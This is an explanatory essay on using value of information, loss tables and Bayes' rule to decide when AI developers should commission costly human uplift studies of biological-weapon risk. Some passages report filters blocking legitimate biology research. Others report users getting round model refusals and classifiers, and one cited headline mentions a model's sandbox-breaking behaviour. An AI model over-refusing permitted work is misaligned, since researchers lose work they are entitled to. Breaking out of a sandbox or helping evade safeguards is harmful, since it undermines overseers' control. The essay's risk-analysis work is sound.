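# Value of information and the decision to commission costly human studies of AI risk

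## What costly human studies add to cheap tests of AI risk

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, the value of information is the most that someone facing a choice should pay to learn something before choosing. A fact that would not change the choice has no value to that person, however interesting it is. Oil companies use the idea to decide whether to drill a test well, and health economists use it to decide whether a new drug needs another clinical trial.

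Companies that build advanced AI face a similar choice. Before a company releases a new model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude), it wants to know whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Automated tests give a rough answer and are cheap enough to run on every model the company builds. The company can also recruit people, give them the model and measure what they manage to do with it, or ask specialists to judge the results. These studies take months, and the larger ones cost millions of dollars.

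### The terms

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 20 in 100 beginners can keep a cell culture alive using only the internet, and 30 in 100 can do it using the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. Paskov, Wei and colleagues point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that the word is a little misleading, since some studies find that access to AI does not help at all.

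An uplift trial is a randomised controlled trial (RCT) that assigns people to work with or without an AI system and compares their results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be keener or better trained, so comparing them with non-users would mix the effect of AI with the effects of motivation and training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of this kind with 153 beginners.

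In an expert-graded study, specialists judge the quality of work done by an AI system or by people using one. For example, virologists might grade laboratory plans that a model has drafted. Many studies are of both kinds, because a trial in which people write plans needs experts to grade them. The term "human study" covers both kinds.

A cheap test, or proxy, is a quick measurement, such as an automated benchmark, that stands in for real-world uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields including biology and chemistry. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes these questions for resembling those in a textbook.

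Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a released model. One example is a classifier, a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at the point where a model could "substantially increase" the ability of people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (TIME, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

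### What each kind of evidence measures

A benchmark scores the model alone, while a trial measures people using the model, so trial results also depend on whether those people ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and can carry out the advice they get. Expert grading covers work that has no answer key, such as a ten-page plan that may be sound in outline but fail because it omits one reagent.

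A benchmark score can overstate or understate what people can achieve with a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments up to 13 hours on difficult computer-based biology problems. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so a benchmark score would have overstated what these participants could achieve with the models. Zhang and colleagues note that benchmarks can also understate what a user could achieve, because most allow the model one attempt at each question, while a determined user can spend hours questioning several models and correcting their mistakes.

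The 4.16 figure calls for some caution. Ten participants answered the written questions, and they alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rotation rather than at random. Everyone also knew whether they had AI, and expectation alone can change how hard people try. Still, the design alone is unlikely to have produced an effect that large.

The gap between benchmark scores and what people achieve with a model's help is wider in laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with strong benchmark scores did not significantly increase the share of beginners who completed the whole procedure.

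Human studies also have limits. Law, treaties and caution keep researchers from asking volunteers to make a weapon, so, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, they often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Even a very good trial therefore measures performance on a substitute task. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed added that a study has to pick one route to the harm, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. The same researcher noted that a trial measures how well people use AI now, whereas a developer releasing a model needs to know how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A benchmark score may be a better guide to that later use, since it is closer to what the model could contribute to a skilled user.

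### The GPT-4 trial and the studies that followed

The historical starting point is a trial of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reported in the company's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. One of the firm's experts scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert then checked the scores.

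Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only thing it tested. The biologists' larger gain may be partly due to their using a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time trying to get round its refusals.

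OpenAI could do little with such a result. With 100 participants, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI kept the number down because of cost and time, and to expose as few people as possible to dangerous information. Paying participants, building software and keeping everything secure took a considerable budget, which OpenAI found few ways to trim. There was also no agreed figure for how large a gain would be dangerous. OpenAI tried counting the answers that scored eight or more, but said that turning scores into a threshold for concern was an unsolved problem. It also pointed out that the usual statistical tests guard against false alarms, although in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. And GPT-4 had been on public release since March 2023, so the trial came too late to inform the decision to launch it.

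Other researchers took up the method. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human studies with AI. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, one at an AI company, one at a government body and one at another kind of organisation. Fourteen were based in the United States. Together they discussed 16 studies, whose main features were as follows.

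| Feature | Studies discussed |
|---|---|
| Total | 16 |
| Mainly about biology or biological risk | 6 |
| Concerned at least partly with worst-case misuse | 7 |
| Randomised, with at least two groups | 15 |
| Median number of participants | 110 |
| Range of participants | under 20 to nearly 5,000 |
| Published | 9 |
| Under review | 4 |
| Not expected to be published | 3 |

Biology was the largest field, and the rest of the studies covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, the social sciences and other subjects. A typical study was about the size of OpenAI's, which is small for detecting subtle effects. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants.

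The sample probably undercounts studies that AI companies run in-house. Paskov and colleagues found interviewees through referrals and interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached. Only one person in industry responded, despite repeated attempts, which they attribute to limits on what company staff may disclose. The three studies that will stay private, for commercial or security reasons, can change decisions only at the organisations that have seen them.

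Some human studies compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave all participants eight hours of working time to speed up the same script for training a model. It randomly assigned them to an older or a newer Claude model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with the older one reached in eight. Comparing models may be more natural when nobody would now do the work without AI, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next and leaves the total uplift unknown.

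### What changed by 2025

While human studies remained slow, cheap tests were losing one of their uses. A low score on a biology benchmark had been informative because a model that cannot answer exam questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make one. By 2025, low scores had become rare. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

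High scores are weaker evidence of danger than low scores were of safety, because a weapon-maker lacks more than knowledge. OpenAI's impression from its GPT-4 trial was that dangerous biological information was already easy to find online, and that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to be what stops people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the resulting position a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high.

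Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps with some of their models the same year. Anthropic also supported the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, hoping for firmer evidence. It judged the results ambiguous and complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

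A developer that applies strong safeguards to every model doesn't need to know which models are dangerous, but those safeguards can also block legitimate work. Much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon is also used in medical research, so a filter strict enough to stop weapon-makers will sometimes block medical researchers too. A human study could spare a developer safeguards it doesn't need, or reveal a danger it would otherwise have missed. Whether to commission one depends on whether, given what the cheap tests show, it would change what anyone does by enough to justify its cost and delay.

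### The idea in an everyday case

Suppose a woman has bought an old car and doesn't know whether its timing belt, the part that keeps the engine's valves in step with its pistons, is worn. A new belt costs $500. A worn one will eventually snap and wreck the engine, which costs $4,000. A mechanic will remove the cover and inspect the belt for $80.

If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the belt is worn, she should replace it unless she learns more, because a 50% chance of losing $4,000 is much worse than a $500 bill. The $80 inspection is then well worth buying, because half the time the mechanic will find the belt sound and save her the $500, an average saving of $250.

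Now suppose that high mileage and a missing service book make her 90% sure that the belt is worn. She would replace it if she had no inspection, so the inspection would save her the $500 only one time in ten. That saving is worth $50 on average, less than the mechanic charges, so she should order the new belt without an inspection. If the service book instead shows that a garage fitted a belt last spring, she will leave it alone, and an inspection is too unlikely to change her mind to be worth $80. The inspection is worthwhile only when she is unsure enough for it to have a good chance of changing her decision. If the mechanic needs the car for a week and she drives to work, she should count the lost week as well as the fee.

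For an AI developer, the cheap tests correspond to the service book, a human study to the inspection, and strong safeguards to the new belt. The developer's position is harder than hers in some respects. A human study can give the wrong answer, which a mechanic inspecting a belt seldom does, and the cost of a misused model can't be looked up the way the cost of a car repair can.

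## Write down the decision and find the point where it switches

The car owner could choose sensibly because she knew her options, the possible states of the belt, and the bill in each case. A developer considering a human study can start the same way, by writing down what it might do, what might be true of the model, and how bad each combination would be. This takes an afternoon and sometimes settles the decision without a study.

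### The loss table

The developer and figures in this example are invented. The developer is about to release a model with either ordinary or strong safeguards. Ordinary safeguards here mean training the model to refuse plainly dangerous requests. Strong safeguards add classifiers that screen biology questions and checks on who may use the model for sensitive work. The model either gives dangerous uplift or it doesn't.

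Strong safeguards cost S = $20 million over the service period, the months before a newer model replaces this one. That sum covers engineering and the losses from legitimate requests that the classifiers wrongly refuse. If the model gives dangerous uplift, the expected harm under ordinary safeguards is D = $100 million. Strong safeguards would still leave a share r = 0.2 of that harm, because some attackers will get around them.

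| Invented example: loss in $ millions | No dangerous uplift | Dangerous uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| Strong safeguards | 20 | 40 |

The 40 in the last cell is the $20 million cost of the safeguards plus the fifth of the harm they fail to prevent.

D is an average over everything that might happen. A model that gives dangerous uplift will most likely never contribute to an attack during its few months of use, but it has a small chance of contributing to a terrible one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion comes to $100 million. D should count harm to everyone, because most of the people who would suffer have no connection with the developer. Counting only the developer's legal bills would make D far too low.

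Two columns are a simplification, since uplift comes in degrees. A developer can add a column for moderate uplift without changing the method.

### The switching point

Let p be the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift, which the developer has to estimate from its cheap tests. With ordinary safeguards the expected loss is pD. With strong safeguards it is S + prD, because the developer pays S whatever the truth is and suffers the remaining harm only if the model is dangerous. The two are equal when

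pD = S + prD

and solving for p gives the switching point:

p* = S / ((1 − r)D) = 20 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.25

If the model is dangerous, strong safeguards prevent (1 − r)D in harm, here $80 million. They are worth their cost when p times $80 million is more than $20 million, which means p is above 25%.

Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerous uplift. Ordinary safeguards then have an expected loss of $10 million and strong ones $22 million, so it should choose ordinary ones. At 30%, ordinary safeguards have an expected loss of $30 million and strong ones $26 million, so it should choose strong ones, even though it still thinks the model is probably harmless.

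The switching point moves when the costs do.

| Change to the invented example | S ($M) | D ($M) | r | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Safeguards cost half as much | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Safeguards cost twice as much | 40 | 100 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Harm is half as large | 20 | 50 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Harm is twice as large | 20 | 200 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Attackers get round safeguards more often | 20 | 100 | 0.6 | 50% |

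Doubling both S and D leaves the switching point unchanged, because only their ratio matters. If S is larger than (1 − r)D, the formula gives a value above 1, so strong safeguards cost more than they save even when the developer is certain the model is dangerous.

The switching point is how likely it must be that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a weapon, before stronger safeguards become the better choice. It is easy to confuse with a capability threshold, which describes the capability itself. A company can define that threshold precisely without knowing how sure it must be that a model has crossed it before strengthening its safeguards.

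### What strong safeguards cost in practice

Anthropic's recent models show where S comes from and how quickly it can change. The company offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, for general use, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is mainly for organisations it has vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 5. Legitimate biologists therefore still get an answer from the older model, so S is smaller than the number of blocked requests suggests. Biologists can also apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This amounts to a third action, between the two in the table, that keeps strong safeguards for unverified users and relaxes them for people the company has checked.

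Safeguards also block fewer legitimate requests as classifiers improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust.

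Suppose $15 million of the invented developer's $20 million comes from refused requests, and a better classifier removes 40% of that. S falls to $14 million and the switching point to 17.5%, so the developer should now use strong safeguards on some models that it would have released with ordinary ones. This holds only if the new classifier, which refuses less, stops as many attackers as the old one did. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the switching point goes back up to about 23%, which reverses most of the drop. A developer that loosens its filters therefore needs to measure r as well as count complaints from biologists.

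### Acting before the evidence is in

Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 followed a rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company had to show that a model was well below each capability threshold or act as though the model had passed it.

The rule works like a very low switching point, though it doesn't include an explicit probability. If a company reads "cannot rule out" as a probability above 5%, then with the invented S and r, that switching point is right only if D is $500 million. If the company reads it as a probability above 1%, D has to be $2.5 billion. A company that adopts such a rule is treating the harm as very large, or the safeguards as very cheap.

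Opus 4's protections belonged to what Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes mixed evidence. In the company's planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants who had Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. But the trials did not test whether participants could build a working weapon, and an earlier laboratory pilot had found no uplift. That pilot was very unlikely to detect any, because it had only eight participants and the internet-only group also carried out its basic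 procedures surprisingly well.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The company treated the system as "High" in biology, the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards, before any study had conclusively shown that the system belonged there.

This kind of precaution is right whenever p is already above p*, even without conclusive evidence. Several things kept p* low for Anthropic. The ASL-3 measures for users were narrow, targeting long, connected help with weapons and leaving alone single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic expected these measures to add only moderate computing costs. It also wanted to practise with the protections before it needed them. If the next model was going to need them anyway, Anthropic would have faced much of the engineering cost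 even without using them for Opus 4.

Precaution can also be wrong. If a filter stops medical researchers from doing useful work, the cost of delayed treatments belongs in S, and it may exceed the cost of the engineering. With S at $60 million, the invented developer should hold off on the filter until it is 75% sure of dangerous uplift. A company that never writes S down can easily forget the cost of these delays, because it falls mostly on people outside the company.

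Once strong safeguards are on, a study can change the decision only by giving the company good enough reason to take them off. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the evidence supported keeping protections in place. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that by early 2026 Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", and that OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 in December as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm.

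### The open question moves

Since then Anthropic has divided its chemical and biological thresholds into CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the tests it ran before releasing the model in September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. According to the card, Opus 5.5 kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and these limit how far it can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic also released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 with protections for CB-1, according to its summary of that model's tests.

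This company's decision about known weapons looks settled. It now routinely applies the CB-1 safeguards to new models. A new trial of whether beginners can follow a known recipe with Claude's help would have to be large and very reassuring before the company removed those safeguards, and the next model would reopen the question within months. Whether a model can help trained people make a new weapon is still an open question, and CB-2 depends on the answer.

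Even the CB-2 question has changed, because Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the old wording covered models that significantly help threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. He says this weakens the policy because the new threshold is strictly harder to pass. He also doubts that a shortage of such specialists is the only obstacle to a novel weapon.

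In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On thezvi's account, that might have been enough to cross the threshold as it was worded before the revision. An expert study commissioned in April to test the old wording would have addressed a threshold that Anthropic had revised by June.

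The judgement on Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, shows how hard it is to act on this kind of evidence. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two difficult scientific tasks and experts graded their reports. On a task about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. On a task about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which of its ideas were new.

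All the time savings are based on guesses about what people would have done without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group would give. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and thezvi agrees. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity researchers think that novice uplift was the wrong thing to measure. Skilled people know what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, so they benefit from a better model sooner than beginners do. By the time a trial shows that beginners can do dangerous work with AI, people with partial training may have been doing it for a year or more. Past attackers also had training. Members with graduate degrees ran the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI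 concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million would kill millions if they could, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 on average among the perhaps 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. On that assumption, a model that equips novices would reach 1,500 times as many would-be killers as one that helps only experts.

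This reply is weaker than it looks, because the number of attackers has to be multiplied by how much AI raises each one's chance of success. If AI adds ten percentage points to an expert's chance, experts matter more unless it adds at least 1 in 15,000 to a beginner's. Making and releasing a pandemic virus takes so many steps that a beginner's gain could well be smaller than that. The assumption that experts and beginners are equally murderous is also a guess. Aum Shinrikyo suggests that organised groups can recruit the training they need. But Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology doctorates a year and almost none of their holders has attacked anybody. More recently, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports the company's claim that it blocked scientists using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons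 development". That is evidence of what trained people ask for, but weaker evidence of what they intended.

The case for studying experts seems stronger for the most capable models, but a developer can choose a study without settling which group is more dangerous, by asking which result would change what it does. For Anthropic, which has already put CB-1 safeguards on its models, that favours studying experts. A company that still releases its models with ordinary safeguards may learn more from a trial with novices. So may one that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

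Novice trials could also inform the narrower decision of how much biology the existing classifiers should block. If a trial found that beginners fail at growing cells and never reach the later steps, a developer might keep its filter tight on cell culture and relax it elsewhere. This decision needs its own table, and a trial meant to inform it should record where people get stuck as well as whether they finish.

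An expert study also needs an action attached to it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the threshold above CBRN-3, the forerunner of CB-1, to require a further level of safeguards called ASL-4, but it left most of the details for a later update. Transformer noted that Anthropic still hadn't defined those safeguards when Opus 4.6 came out. Without a definition, nobody could estimate what they would cost, or therefore how sure the company should be before adopting them.

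### Putting a figure on catastrophic harm

The invented example takes D as given, but a real developer has to estimate it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long estimated the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They pick scenarios that specify who attacks, what they attack and how. For each scenario, they first estimate what would happen in a world without AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Then they ask experts how far a given piece of evidence, such as a benchmark score or the result of an uplift study, should shift each estimate. The experts give a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from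 those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

The invented developer might reach its $100 million as follows. It thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody attempts a serious biological attack with its model during the service period. If the model gives dangerous uplift, it raises that person's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The developer assumes a successful attack would kill 10,000 people and values each life at $10 million, a little less than US transport regulators do when they assess safety rules. The loss from a successful attack is then $100 billion, and multiplying it by 0.5 and 0.002 gives $100 million.

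Each of those inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks, where harm is measured in dollars and there are many incidents to learn from. There is much less data on biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray and colleagues cite, start from the result of an uplift study. They ask, for instance, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. A developer needs an estimate like this to learn anything about D from a trial result.

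A company that releases a model has already weighed deaths against refused requests, whether or not it wrote anything down. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerous uplift and chooses ordinary safeguards at the invented prices, it is acting as though D were less than $250 million. Many people will object that nobody can put a price on a catastrophe, or that it is wrong to weigh deaths this way. Regulators who will not name a price still accept some risk. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would bring down an aircraft, provided that they happen less than once in a billion flying hours. A developer that dislikes pricing lives could likewise choose its switching point directly, as "cannot rule out" rules in effect do. I think that is reasonable, as long as the company states the probability it has chosen.

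Others mean that the numbers are too uncertain to use. Anthropic admits that its own staff debate how large biological risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it. This is a serious difficulty, but D only has to be accurate enough to show which side of the switching point the developer is on.

| D in the invented example (S = $20M, r = 0.2) | Switching point |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 25% |
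| $1 billion | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.25% |
| $100 billion | 0.025% |

If the developer puts p at 10%, it should choose strong safeguards whenever D is above $250 million, so experts who disagree about whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion can still agree on what to do. If p is about 1%, the same disagreement changes the decision, because the developer should then choose strong safeguards only if D is above about $2.5 billion.

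The objection is partly right, though it doesn't defeat the method. As D grows, the switching point falls towards zero, so a developer that takes the worst scenarios seriously will use strong safeguards on any model it has real doubts about. A human study is then unlikely to change that choice, because it would have to bring the probability down to a fraction of a percent, and a study with a few hundred participants is unlikely to do that.

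When D is very large, the table also needs another option, because strong safeguards still let a fifth of the harm through. With D at $10 billion and p at 10%, the remaining expected harm is $200 million, and the developer should consider not offering the model to the general public. Suppose that holding it back would cost $150 million in lost benefits. The expected loss under strong safeguards, in millions of dollars, is 20 + p × 0.2 × 10,000, which reaches 150 when p is 6.5%. Above this second switching point the developer should hold the model back, and a study that could move the probability from 10% to 4% would be worth a good deal. Someone who compared only ordinary and strong safeguards would miss this and conclude that the study was useless.

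### Name the decision first

The most common error is to commission a study because the subject is frightening and ask what the results mean only after they arrive. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had this problem because the model was already on sale and nobody had agreed how large a gain would be dangerous. Mythos 5.2 is a milder case, since Anthropic had a decision to make, but outsiders can't tell which results would have changed it.

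The remedy is to write a short note, before anyone recruits participants, that gives the decision, the person who will make it, the date, and which results would lead to which action. The invented developer might write that its head of safety will choose the safeguards on 1 March, picking ordinary ones if the study brings the probability of dangerous uplift below 25% and strong ones otherwise. If the company would use strong safeguards whatever the study found, it should cancel the study or find another decision the study could inform.

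Sometimes that decision belongs to someone other than the company paying for the trial. A government writing rules for the whole industry might learn a lot from a trial that would change nothing at the company. The note should then name the government department and the rule, and use the department's figures for S and D, which may be very different from the company's.

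## Turn cheap test results into a probability

To use the switching point, a developer needs a figure for p, the probability that its model gives dangerous uplift. The developer can start with a rough estimate and use Bayes' rule to update it as results from the cheap tests come in.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

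posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the developer's probability before it sees a result, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous models that would produce the result, divided by the share of harmless models that would, where "harmless" means only that a model does not give dangerous uplift. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change the developer's probability.

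Suppose the hypothetical developer starts with a 0.25 probability that its model is dangerous and runs a sharp test, which 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds from 1/3 to 1.5 and the probability to 0.60. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which lowers the odds from 1/3 to 1/24 and the probability to 0.04.

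Suppose the test is nearly saturated, so that 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and raises the probability of danger from 0.25 to 0.27, while a fail has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers it to 0.14. Counting models gives the same answers without using odds. Among 400 hypothetical models, a quarter of them dangerous, the results would be as follows:

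| Invented example | Dangerous models (100) | Harmless models (300) | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the sharp test | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Fail the sharp test | 10 | 240 | 4% |
| Pass the saturated test | 90 | 240 | 27% |
| Fail the saturated test | 10 | 60 | 14% |

The sharp test may be enough to decide which safeguards to use. The switching point is 25%, and a pass clearly favors strong safeguards while a fail favors ordinary ones. A pass on the saturated test puts the probability two percentage points above the switching point, so a small error in any input would reverse the choice. A pass is also the likely result on that test, since 330 of the 400 models pass.

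Both tests catch the same 90 dangerous models. The saturated one is worse only because so many harmless models pass it too. People can easily overlook this when they judge a benchmark by how alarming its questions look.

The posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the prior. With the sharp test, the developer has a 37.5% chance of ending at 60% and a 62.5% chance of ending at 4%, which averages 25%. So a developer that is already sure its new model will pass, because the previous one did, learns nothing from the pass. If its starting estimate already assumed a pass, raising the estimate again when the result arrives would be a mistake.

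### Why cheap tests rule danger out better than they rule it in

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model is safe when almost every dangerous model would have passed. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass an easy knowledge test. If the probability that a model is dangerous again starts at 25%, a fail lowers it to below 1%, while a pass raises it only to 35%.

Knowledge tests tend to behave like this because an attacker needs much more than knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats some cyberattacks as a chain of phases that must all succeed, and multiplies the chances of success in each phase. The same arithmetic applies to an invented biological attack with one knowledge step and three practical steps. A beginner has a 20% chance of getting through the knowledge step and a 10% chance at each of the others, so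 the whole attack succeeds 0.02% of the time. Help from a model with perfect knowledge raises the first chance to 100% and the chance of the whole attack succeeding to 0.1%. That gain of 0.08 percentage points is less than half of the 0.2 points behind the invented $100 million of harm.

If the beginner's chance of succeeding at each practical step is 20% instead of 10%, the same model adds 0.64 points, more than three times the dangerous amount. The benchmark score is the same in both cases because the benchmark doesn't measure the practical steps. A model that lacked the knowledge would add little in either case. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for biology from expected harm and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number.

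A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes several of the leading biology benchmarks, found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and that GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong, a very capable model can score poorly even though an attacker who gets round the refusals could obtain correct answers. SecureBio therefore also reports scores on the answered questions alone, but those questions may not be typical of the rest. A developer can avoid most of this problem by testing its model before adding the safeguards.

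### How a benchmark saturates

As models improve, harmless ones also start to reach a benchmark's pass mark. The benchmark saturates even though no one has changed it, and a test that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones becomes like the second invented case.

In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests that eight AI companies had publicly described. It found that on most of the published benchmarks, models had gone from generally scoring below human experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them two years later. Epoch AI concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Benchmarks still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

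The questions are part of the problem. In one section of LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, the model has to spot errors that the setters put into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear how passing relates to risk.

A developer can raise the pass mark or write harder questions. That helps if harmless models fall below the new mark and dangerous ones still reach it, but nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. If the mark is too high, dangerous models will fail too, and a failing score will no longer rule out danger.

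### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

Epoch AI named the Virology Capabilities Test as one important exception to the general saturation. SecureBio built it from 322 questions about practical problems in virology, such as working out why an experiment failed. Many of the questions draw on know-how that textbooks leave out. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

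That explains why even virologists averaged only about 22% on questions in their own areas, with the internet but without AI or help from colleagues. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI.

The beginners' lead over the virologists is less reliable than it looks. The beginners had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes, and the beginners attempted only 60 of the 322 questions. The gap between the two groups of beginners is more reliable because both worked under the same rules.

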